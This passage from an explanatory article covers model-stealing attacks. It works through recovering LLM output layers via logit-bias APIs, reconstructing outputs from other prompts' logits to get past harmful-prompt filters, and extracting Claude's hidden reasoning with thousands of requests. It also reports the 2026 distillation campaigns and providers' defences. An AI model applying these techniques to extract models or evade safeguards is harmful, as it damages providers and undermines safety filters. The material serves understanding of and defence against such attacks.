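W = [[1, 0], [0, 1], [1, 1], [2, −1], [−1, 1]].

Suppose three prompts lead to the hidden states (1, 2), (3, 1) and (2, −1). The attacker sees neither these states nor W, only the logits:

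| Token | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 1 | −2 | −3 |

The third column is the second minus the first, and the logits for any other prompt would also be a linear combination of the first two columns. So the table has rank two, which is the width of the model.

Real outputs contain rounding errors, so no column is an exact combination of the others. Carlini and colleagues handle this with a singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into rank-one pieces and gives the size of each. For the table above, the sizes are 9.49, 4.47 and 0. If every logit were off by about 0.01, the last size would typically be about 0.02, still hundreds of times smaller than the second. The attacker looks for the largest such drop. On five of six open models, the method found the width to within one dimension.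 The exception was GPT-2 Small, where it gave 757 instead of 768 because the model's hidden states occupy only 757 dimensions.

The same table gives W up to an invertible linear map. If the attacker takes the first two columns as an estimate of W, they equal WG with G = [[1, 3], [2, 1]]. (The singular value decomposition gives a different basis of the same subspace, with better numerical precision.) The attacker can't determine G from the logits, because replacing W by WG and every hidden state h by G⁻¹h leaves the logits unchanged. Carlini and colleagues prove that nobody can recover W exactly from the logits of a transformer with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output.

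The estimate is still enough to predict missing logits. If tokens 1 and 2 have logits 4 and 1 on a new prompt, the other three tokens must have logits 5, 7 and −3.

### From log-probabilities to logits

No production API that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned full logit vectors. OpenAI's API returned the log probabilities of the five most likely tokens. It also let customers add a bias between −100 and 100 to the logits of up to 300 tokens, for instance to block unwanted words. Together, these two features were enough to reconstruct every logit.

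In the example, the most likely token after prompt 2 is token 4, with a logit of 5. To measure token 5, the attacker adds a bias of 10 to its logit, which raises it from −2 to 8 and makes token 5 the most likely. The API then returns about −0.073 for token 5 and −3.073 for token 4. Both numbers contain the same unknown normalising term, so subtracting the second from the first cancels it and gives 3. Subtracting the bias leaves −7, the true gap between the two logits. The attacker learns every logit relative to token 4 in this way, but can't learn more from the probabilities, because adding a constant to all the logits leaves the probabilities unchanged.

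When each answer includes five log-probabilities, an attacker can compare four tokens with the reference token in one query, so a vocabulary of 100,000 takes 25,000 queries per prompt. An attacker who wants only the width d can skip most of these queries by measuring slightly more than d tokens. Carlini and colleagues also used biases to make the model repeat one token many times, so that each step of a single answer gave logits for a new, longer prompt.

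They ran the attack on five OpenAI models with the company's permission:

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the full layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (not carried out) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

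OpenAI confirmed all five widths but asked the researchers not to publish the last two. For ada and babbage, the typical error in a recovered weight was below 0.001 with the best choice of G, compared with about 0.02 for a randomly initialised matrix.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently found the same weakness in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. The API they studied gave several slightly different answers to the same query, perhaps because OpenAI ran copies of the model on different hardware. They told the copies apart by the gap between the two most likely tokens, which stays the same when the attacker biases only other tokens. For a model like gpt-3.5-turbo with four such copies, they estimated that recovering the whole subspace would cost $2,724, compared with $512 for an API with consistent answers.

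Researchers collected nearly 6,000 outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo and found that the singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. Widths are usually powers of two, so they guessed that the model's true width was 4,096 and that about 500 corrupted outputs had raised the estimate. OpenAI did not disclose the width, so the guess is unconfirmed.

Finlayson and colleagues think the leak is partly useful to customers. The subspace identifies a model and even the particular training checkpoint. If a provider's logits change but the subspace doesn't, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only other layers. Once someone publishes the subspace, anyone can get a full output from about 800 calls instead of 25,000, because d logits determine the rest.

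### What the providers changed

Carlini and colleagues informed the affected companies before publication, and OpenAI and Google modified their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. OpenAI had already stopped returning log-probabilities for prompt tokens in 2023.

The proposed defences all have drawbacks. Removing the bias option would stop the attack but also block legitimate uses, such as forcing an answer into a fixed format. Refusing to combine biases with log-probabilities makes the attack about ten times more expensive but doesn't prevent it. An attacker who sees only the chosen token can raise another token's bias until the model chooses that token instead, and the smallest bias that does this equals the gap between the two logits. The best version of this method takes 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 for the method that uses log-probabilities. A provider can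 also fake the width by adding extra columns to W and feeding them random noise, which made GPT-2 Small look 1,024 wide.

The 2024 results are now dated, because OpenAI has retired ada and babbage and the interface has changed. In October 2025, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) wrote in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* that OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that still gave access to log-probabilities. That access covered only a handful of models and required workarounds. Some leakage remains. In April 2026, *What do your logits know?* (2026) treated the 20 highest logits as available to an ordinary user. Classifiers trained on those 20 numbers predicted, with better than chance accuracy, details of the input that the user's question hadn't asked about. This exposes what the model has stored about an input, but not the model's weights.

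Learning more about W is possible in principle. Most language models rescale the hidden state to a fixed length just before the last multiplication, so the hidden states lie on a sphere and the logits on an ellipsoid. Fitting this ellipsoid would determine W up to a rotation, which removes about half of the d² unknown numbers in G. Finlayson and colleagues estimated the price of the necessary outputs in September 2025 at about $1,000 for babbage-002 and over $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo. Computation time is an even bigger obstacle, because doubling the width multiplies the fitting time by 64. They tested their method on a real model of width 64 and cautiously extrapolated that fitting a typical model with 70 billion parameters would take thousands of years.

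### A subspace instead of directions

The output-layer attack recovers the number of dimensions in the hidden state and the subspace that the columns of W span, but not the hidden directions. Since G can mix the hidden coordinates in any invertible way, the attacker can't attribute any part of the result to an individual unit. The span of several gradients in a smooth network also doesn't determine the individual directions, but the subspace recovered here lies in the space of outputs.

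The two kinds of attack also need different control over the input. The methods for finding directions need inputs from a continuous space, but a customer of a language model can submit only tokens. The output-layer attack works with tokens because it can use any d prompts whose hidden states are linearly independent, and random prompts provide them.

Carlini and colleagues list further reasons why the attacks on ReLU networks don't carry over to language models. These models use other activations, contain components such as attention and normalisation, return answers of limited precision, and are far larger than any network those attacks have extracted. They also see no obvious way to go from recovering the last layer to recovering the one before it. The last layer of LLaMA 7B has about 131 million weights, or 2% of the model.

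### Learning an attention layer from queries

Attention is the component that lets tokens influence one another. Its simplest form has a single head and takes a sequence of vectors x1, ..., xN as input. Each vector xi gets a score xiᵀAxN, which compares it with the last vector. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the numbers b·xi. The matrix A and the vector b are the unknown parameters. The weights depend on products of different inputs, so this function is not a sum of features and Liu's theorem doesn't apply.

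Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, show that a learner can recover A and b exactly with d² + d queries if b isn't zero. The learner can query any sequence of real vectors and receives the exact output as a single number.

If a sequence contains only one vector x, that vector has a weight of 1, so the oracle returns b·x, and d such queries determine b. To find A, the learner uses sequences of two vectors. Suppose d = 2 and b = (2, 1), and the learner submits (1, 1) followed by (1, 0). The two vectors have the values 3 and 2. If the oracle returns 2.731, the weight on the first must be 0.731. With two vectors, the weight depends only on the difference between their scores, so here the difference is log(0.731/0.269) = 1. This is the entry of A in the second row and first column. In general, each query gives one linear equation for a column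 of A, and d equations determine the column.

Comparable guarantees for learning from random examples need substantial assumptions about the data or the training. With queries, a single attention head is easier to recover than a layer of ReLU units, because the learner can isolate the one non-linear step and invert it. Bhattamishra and colleagues also reduce the number of queries to order rd when A has low rank r, as it usually does in practice. Under additional conditions, they can handle small errors in the answers and recover the parameters approximately from yes-or-no labels.

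The learner can also handle an attention head followed by a ReLU network without biases. Changing the sign of every input vector leaves the attention scores unchanged and turns each ReLU(t) into ReLU(−t). Since ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t, subtracting the two outputs removes the ReLUs and leaves a plain attention head. The learner recovers A from this head, then needs a separate algorithm for the ReLU network, such as the kink-based method of Milli and colleagues.

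Real transformers add up the outputs of several heads, so different parameters can produce the same function. For example, two heads with the same matrix A always assign the same attention weights, so the output depends only on the sum of their vectors b. Bhattamishra and colleagues therefore treat several heads only when the heads occupy perpendicular subspaces and the learner knows a basis for each.

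Kim and Kim (2026), in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, removed this restriction in August 2026. They merge heads that share a matrix, discard those whose combined vector is zero, and recover the rest. Their learner picks two vectors u and q and submits q + tu, for some step t, followed by m copies of q. It then subtracts the output for q alone. Each head contributes

cr/(m + r),

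where r = exp(t·uᵀAq) and c = t·(u·b). The learner sees only the sum over all heads, but it can vary m. With two heads, the results for m = 1, 2, 3 and 4 might be 2.333, 1.929, 1.650 and 1.444. The only function of the required form that fits is 2/(m + 2) + 10/(m + 5), so the heads have r = 2 with c = 1, and r = 5 with c = 2. For H heads, 2H values of m are enough.

Every choice of u and q gives such a list, but the entries aren't labeled by head. The learner matches entries across lists with queries that use sums of earlier vectors. The exponent in r is linear in u, so the exponents for u1 and u2 add up to the exponent for u1 + u2 only if they come from the same head.

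The whole procedure takes exactly 4Hd² − 2H + 1 queries, each with at most 2H + 1 vectors. For eight heads in 100 dimensions, that is 319,985 queries. It succeeds with probability one if the answers and all calculations are exact and the learner knows H. If the learner knows only an upper limit on the number of heads, that limit replaces H in the formula. When the answers contain small errors, the resulting error in the parameters is, under further conditions, at most proportional to the error in the answers. However, Kim and Kim give a two-head example showing that no single constant of proportionality works for all models.

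Both results assume an oracle that language-model providers don't offer. The learner chooses arbitrary vectors as tokens and observes the output of one attention layer, with at most a ReLU network after it. A real language model passes the tokens through many more layers before it produces any output.

### Learning the distribution instead of the weights

Other theoretical work treats a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of T tokens, regardless of its architecture. The learner tries to produce a second distribution that is close to the first in total variation, meaning that the two give every event nearly the same probability. The learner submits only tokens, as a customer would.

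*Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (Liu and Moitra, 2024) assumes the weakest oracle of this kind, which takes the beginning of a text and returns a random continuation without any probabilities. For each length of beginning, the probabilities of the continuations form a table with a row for every possible continuation and a column for every beginning of that length. If every such table has rank at most S, the learner can get within η of the true distribution in total variation. The number of queries and the running time are polynomial in S, the text length T, 1/η and the vocabulary size.

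For each length, the learner selects a small set of beginnings whose continuation probabilities can be combined to give those of every other beginning of that length. It then stores how to express each selected beginning, extended by one token, in terms of the set for the next length. Small errors would multiply with every token, so the algorithm corrects its estimate after each step by solving a convex optimisation problem. Liu and Moitra assume only low rank, whereas an earlier result needed a further condition. Their theorem covers all hidden Markov models with S states, which move at random between hidden states and emit a token at each step. However, such models are too simple to produce meaningful language, so little can be concluded from the result about current language models.

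*Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, October 2025) proposed a more realistic condition, which uses logits instead of probabilities. Its table has a row for each beginning and a column for each pair of a continuation and a next token. Each cell contains the logit of that token after the beginning and the continuation. The output layer limits the columns for any one continuation to rank d, but it doesn't by itself force the whole table to have low rank, because each continuation can add new dimensions.

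Golowich and colleagues measured the table for several open models with up to 10,000 beginnings and as many continuations, keeping the 50 most likely tokens for each continuation. The singular values fell steadily, with the ith roughly proportional to i^(−α). For OLMo-7b, α was about 0.536. When α is above 1/2, a fixed rank is enough for any given relative accuracy, however large the table; below 1/2, the rank needed grows with the table. An untrained version of the smaller OLMo-1b had an α of about 0.374, so training creates the structure.

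But 0.536 is only just above the threshold. If the power law continued indefinitely, a rank of about 9,000 would capture half of the table's total squared size, and capturing 90% would take a rank of about 4 × 10^13. Small changes in α change these figures greatly, but a fixed rank can still be enormous.

Even with a moderate rank, Golowich and colleagues could express the logits after a target prompt as a weighted sum of the logits after other prompts, some of them random strings of tokens. They then generated text for the target by querying only these other prompts. Over 15 tokens, the result was closer to the model's own distribution than any of their baselines, including an earlier training checkpoint of the same model. They point out that an attacker might use this to get past filters that block harmful prompts. Their experiment didn't demonstrate such an attack, because they had to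 query the target prompt to find the weights. They expect that another model could supply the weights, but they didn't test this.

*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025), a second paper by the same three researchers, gives the corresponding learning guarantee. It assumes an oracle that accepts any sequence of tokens and returns the log-probability of every possible next token. If a table of rank k approximates the logits well on average, a polynomial-time algorithm learns a distribution close to the original. Random samples alone wouldn't be enough, because even models of logit rank two can encode a problem that researchers believe is computationally hard. When the logits themselves form a table of rank k, the learner's copy keeps a hidden state of k numbers and multiplies it by a token-specific matrix as each new token arrives.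 The copy needn't share any weights with the original model.

The theorem requires the approximation error to fall like 1/k^C as the rank k grows, for a sufficiently large constant C. For the open model OLMo2-1b, Golowich and colleagues measured an error that falls like 1/k^0.1, so halving the error requires a rank about 1,000 times higher. They say that many APIs support the oracle, but this overstates its availability after the restrictions of 2024.

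They also ran a simplified version of the algorithm on TinyStories-8M, an eight-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. With a rank of 4,000, the copy produced readable but odd sentences, such as one in which an upset baby bear "still soundly looked down the newspaper".

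## What hidden-direction extraction adds to the risk of model theft

A thief may be able to make a good enough copy of a large language model by training a new model on its answers, without recovering its hidden directions. In 2025 and 2026, US developers accused Chinese companies of copying their models this way on a huge scale. Direction recovery threatens much smaller systems, but it gives a thief some things that a copy trained on answers doesn't.

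### From stolen formulas to copied answers

The first models that researchers took from commercial services were simple. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr and colleagues attacked Amazon and BigML, which trained models on customers' data and sold access to the predictions. One type of model was logistic regression, which returns the probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(w·x + b))).

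Since log(p/(1 − p)) = w·x + b, each answer gives one linear equation, and d + 1 answers determine the d weights and the bias. Suppose a model has two inputs, and the service returns 0.5 at (0, 0), 0.731 at (1, 0) and 0.119 at (0, 1). The log-odds are 0, 1 and −2, so b = 0 and w = (1, −2). The model is a single ridge function whose response the thief already knows, so three queries give both the direction and the whole function.

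A language model has far too many unknowns for hidden-direction extraction, so people copy its behaviour by distillation. Chinese researchers have done this openly. The Straits Times article *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals as chip curbs bite* describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, including a paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers there selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

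The accusations concern covert use on a much larger scale. According to Just Security, Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API as early as 2024. OpenAI told a US House committee in a February 2026 memo, quoted in The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*, that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs for distillation. Google reported similar attempts against its Gemini models.

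Anthropic published the most detailed report, as Toner (2026) noted in testimony to the US Senate's judiciary committee. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges (each a prompt and its answer) with its model Claude. In June, it accused Alibaba of another 28.8 million exchanges, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. By September, Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese developers in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). That month, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI named six in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026).

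| Company | Exchanges counted by Anthropic (September report) | Period in 2026 | Named by the US agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | Yes |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July | Yes |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Yes |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | Yes |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | No |
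| MiniMax | No new count (over 13 million in the February report) | | Yes |
| SenseTime | No count | | No |
| StepFun | Not accused by Anthropic | | Yes |

Some prompts came from people outside the companies. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek and Moonshot secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's answers as their own models' work, and kept exchanges for training. SenseTime allegedly bought conversations from data vendors, who had obtained them from services that resell access to Claude.

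### How far the evidence goes

Anthropic attributed the first three campaigns "with high confidence" using internet addresses, request metadata, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, observations by other firms. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, the accounts moved nearly half their traffic to it within 24 hours.

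These grounds are plausible, but outsiders can't check them because Anthropic didn't publish the logs. Anthropic competes with the developers it accuses. It also supports export controls on advanced chips, and argued in the same statement that distillation strengthens the case for them.

The counts also need careful interpretation, because an exchange is not necessarily a stolen training example. Anthropic says Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. Some accounts in Alibaba's pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so an account alone doesn't show who sent a request.

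The US agencies go further than Anthropic and call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Their account contains at least one error, because they list GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. They also say that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, but the only attempt on Fable that Anthropic describes was Zhipu's, which failed.

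The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek and its parent company did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about the OpenAI memo. Moonshot told Chinese media that its Kimi K3 model had improved because of changes to its architecture, not distillation, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). OpenAI has since linked people associated with Moonshot to part of an effort to extract its models' protected reasoning. But in July, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would not confirm that Kimi K3 was a product of distillation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called Chinese open models "excellent" and urged the government to let American firms use them.

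How much the copying helped is also disputed. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic reports large gains from distillation in its own research, using fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but gives no figures.

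The published papers show that Chinese developers, including Alibaba's researchers, have trained models on the outputs of American models. Several companies and the US government have also made claims about fraud and the scale of covert campaigns, but these remain allegations.

### Which route a thief would choose

The two routes make quite different demands:

| | Distillation | Direction recovery |
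|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Ordinary prompts, even other people's | Real numbers that the thief chooses, often unlike normal data |
| Answers | Text | Precise scores, or a vast number of labels |
| Knowledge of the target | None of its internal design | Usually the type of activation, often the architecture |
| Result | A different model that behaves similarly | The units themselves, and from them the function |
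| Targets | Commercial language models | Small networks, mostly in laboratory tests |

To steal a large language model, a thief would choose distillation. The 2020 attack on ReLU networks doesn't work on such a model, which accepts only tokens and has many layers with other activations. Even if it did, at the attack's rate of about 30 queries per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters would require about 210 billion queries. This would take more than 190 years at nearly 3 million queries a day, the peak that Anthropic reports for Alibaba. The output-layer attacks of 2024 worked on commercial language models, but recovered only part of a single layer.

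Distillation also suits competitors because they can choose a different architecture or a smaller size for the copy, and can select only the skills they lack. Shanghai Jiao Tong's 10,750 examples would be useless for working out o1's weights, but they could improve a model that can already write and calculate.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that measures against distillation mainly affect post-training, which refines a model for particular tasks. Pretraining, which builds the model's basic abilities, needs far more computing power. A thief who recovered every weight of a large model would get the results of both stages without paying for either, so complete extraction would be worth more than distillation if anyone could do it. At present, a thief who wants the exact weights would do better to break into a computer that stores them.

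### Where recovering the units is realistic

Direction recovery suits a small, fully connected network that accepts arbitrary numbers and returns a precise score. A bank's fraud detector might come close to this description. If it had 30 inputs and 20 hidden units, it would have about 640 parameters, and an attack using 30 queries per parameter would take roughly 19,000 queries.

A real scoring service could still hinder the attack unintentionally. Some inputs, such as the number of late payments, can only be whole numbers, so the attacker can't take small steps around a kink. The service may report the score as a whole number, or transform the inputs first in a way the customer doesn't know. Many scoring models aren't neural networks. Those built from decision trees have no hidden directions, although Tramèr and colleagues found other ways to extract single trees.

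The thief's motive is also different here, because a small classifier costs little to train and stealing one saves little money. A fraudster would want to know exactly which transactions the model lets through, and a competitor might want to learn how the model weights its inputs. If an approximate answer is enough, training a copy on the model's scores is easier and requires no search for kinks.

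Models on phones, cameras and other devices are more exposed because the attacker can query them without an account or a charge. At 1,000 queries a second, the three million queries of the 2020 attack would take 50 minutes. But someone who owns the device can often read the weights from its storage, so queries matter mainly when the hardware keeps the weights encrypted. These models also often calculate with 8-bit numbers to save power, which makes their outputs much coarser than the 64-bit outputs the attack used.

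### What the exact weights are good for

With a functionally equivalent copy, an attacker can prepare an attack in private and know that it will work on the original. The three-unit network from the beginning,

f(x1, x2) = 2 ReLU(3x1 + 4x2 − 5) − ReLU(2x2) + ReLU(−4x1 + 3x2),

can serve as an alarm that goes off when f(x) is above zero. The input (1, 1) sets it off, with a score of 2. The first two units are on there, so the gradient is (6, 8) − (0, 2) = (6, 6). An attacker who has the weights can calculate that the smallest change that silences the alarm is to reduce both inputs by 1/6. At (5/6, 5/6), the score is exactly zero. The service's owner sees no failed attempts, because the attacker made them all on the copy.

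A behavioural copy can also guide such an attack, but with less certainty. If the copy's score is slightly wrong near the boundary, the attacker can compensate by changing the input a little more. This fails where the copy is badly wrong, as the copies that Jagielski and colleagues trained often were on random inputs.

Exact weights can also reveal training data, although the known demonstration needs unusual preparation. In *Privacy Backdoors*, Feng and Tramèr (2024) consider an attacker who publishes a pretrained model after tampering with its weights so that some first-layer units act as traps, each of which is on for only a few inputs. The victim downloads the model and finetunes it on private data.

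Suppose a private image x̂ activates a trap with weights w and bias b. Let g be the derivative of the training error with respect to the trap's output, and let η be the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. One step changes the weights to w − ηg·x̂ and the bias to b − ηg. The attacker has made g very large by having a large weight multiply the trap's output later in the network, so the old values hardly matter and the new weights are nearly a multiple of the image.

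If ηg is 100 and the image's first pixel is 0.5, the trap's new weight for that pixel is about −50 and its bias is about −100. To read the pixel, the attacker sends queries with all the other pixels set to zero and varies the first pixel's value, c, until the trap switches. It switches when −50c − 100 = 0, at c = −2, so the attacker recovers the original value as −1/c = 0.5. Repeating this for each of the 3,072 values in a small colour image takes fewer than 10,000 queries in total, or about three per value.

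The same training step also keeps the trap off for any valid image, with pixel values between 0 and 1, because the trap's input is now at most about −100. Later images therefore don't overwrite the first. But the attacker now has to submit negative pixel values to find the kink, so this version of the attack would fail against a service that accepted only valid images.

The black-box demonstration used a three-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 images, in which 64 of the 256 units in one layer served as traps. Feng and Tramèr assume that the victim adjusts all the weights during finetuning and that the attacker can query the model with any real-valued inputs. Some traps fail because a correctly classified image doesn't close the trap, and because two images in the same training step can leave a mixture. The attacker doesn't need very precise answers, because a rough picture is enough and only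 the first layer matters.

Feng and Tramèr also reconstructed images and sentences from two backdoored transformers, but they had to read the finetuned weights directly. None of this shows that the weights of a network without a backdoor reveal its training data. In an ordinary unit, contributions from many inputs add up, so no single one stands out.

### What providers can do about each route

A daily limit on queries works best against an attacker with one account, because someone with thousands can get around it. At 1,000 queries a day, the three million queries of the 2020 attack would take one account more than eight years. Anthropic says that Alibaba's campaign used more than 3,500 accounts at its peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day. That is fewer than 860 per account, so a limit of 1,000 would hardly have slowed it. An attacker with that many accounts could also complete the 2020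 attack in a day.

Providers therefore look for accounts that act together. Anthropic describes identical prompt patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing as warning signs. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend watching for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and for subscriptions with far more traffic than one person could produce. Such monitoring could also expose direction recovery, because the attacker sends thousands of nearly identical inputs to measure slopes.

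The evidence that monitoring stops distillation is mixed. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba allegedly moved its traffic to a second pool. An investigation summarised by ASIS International found that Chinese users and firms kept their access through proxies and resellers after US companies tightened their controls. Two public code repositories for this purpose had about 11,000 copies and modified versions.

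Anthropic says that Zhipu gave up trying to collect Fable's cyber skills and turned to models with weaker safeguards. Zhipu's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, also missed its planned November 2026 release. A source told Reuters that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were partly to blame, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This is the most direct sign so far that the safeguards matter, but it comes from a single anonymous source.

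Monitoring misses distillers who buy conversations that other people had, because the provider sees only ordinary customers. Martindale (2026) calls this route elusive in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*. Direction recovery can't use bought conversations, because each query depends on the answers to earlier ones or follows a special pattern.

Checking inputs works better against direction recovery than against distillation. Distillers send normal prompts, some of them from real customers, so no single prompt looks unusual. Direction recovery often needs inputs that no customer would send. Most of the queries in Liu's algorithm lie far outside the range of valid images, and the traps of Feng and Tramèr open only for negative pixels. A range check would block both, but it wouldn't block a search for kinks within the permitted range. The evidence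 for input checks comes from the mathematics of the attacks, not from tests on deployed services.

Withholding scores also mainly hinders direction recovery. Attacks that see only labels still work, but they need thousands of times more queries. Rounding the scores is a weaker defense, because attackers can take longer steps. Distilling a language model takes text rather than scores, so providers hide the model's written reasoning instead. Claude now gives a summary of it, which Anthropic says is less useful for training. Hiding the reasoning completely has proved difficult. One developer tested more than 12,000 different requests to extract it. Claude rejected most, but a few worked, and the developer used those for a larger campaign.

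The US agencies also suggest subtly altering the answers to suspected distillers. An honest customer wrongly suspected of distilling would then get worse answers without knowing it. The agencies report that distillers already run quality checks to detect such countermeasures. An attacker trying to recover hidden directions would find it hard to remove a small error that is a fixed function of the input.

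OpenAI's and Anthropic's contracts restrict the use of their outputs to train competing models, and a provider could forbid probing for weights in the same way. But a contract binds only the customer who agreed to it, and is hard to enforce against someone with a false identity or a stolen key. The Straits Times notes that distillation itself isn't illegal. When US officials raised distillation in Chengdu in July 2026, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments.

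The US government has threatened more direct action against distillation than it has taken. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and the Entity List, a trade blacklist, would be "on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation campaigns. By then, an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the list, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing (Stan, 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*). China warned of countermeasures in September. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) argues that a White House memo on distillation aims to keep access to advanced AI, and competition over it, in line with American interests.

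A rule that took effect on November 19 may have more influence, although it concerns computing power. Operators of certain data centres outside the US now need a licence to provide large amounts of advanced computing remotely to companies headquartered in China. According to VOA, some existing providers have until February 17, 2027 to get permission. The rule could slow down a distiller that has all the answers it wants, because the distiller still has to train its own model. The rule would make no difference to someone copying a small scoring model, which takes very little computing power.
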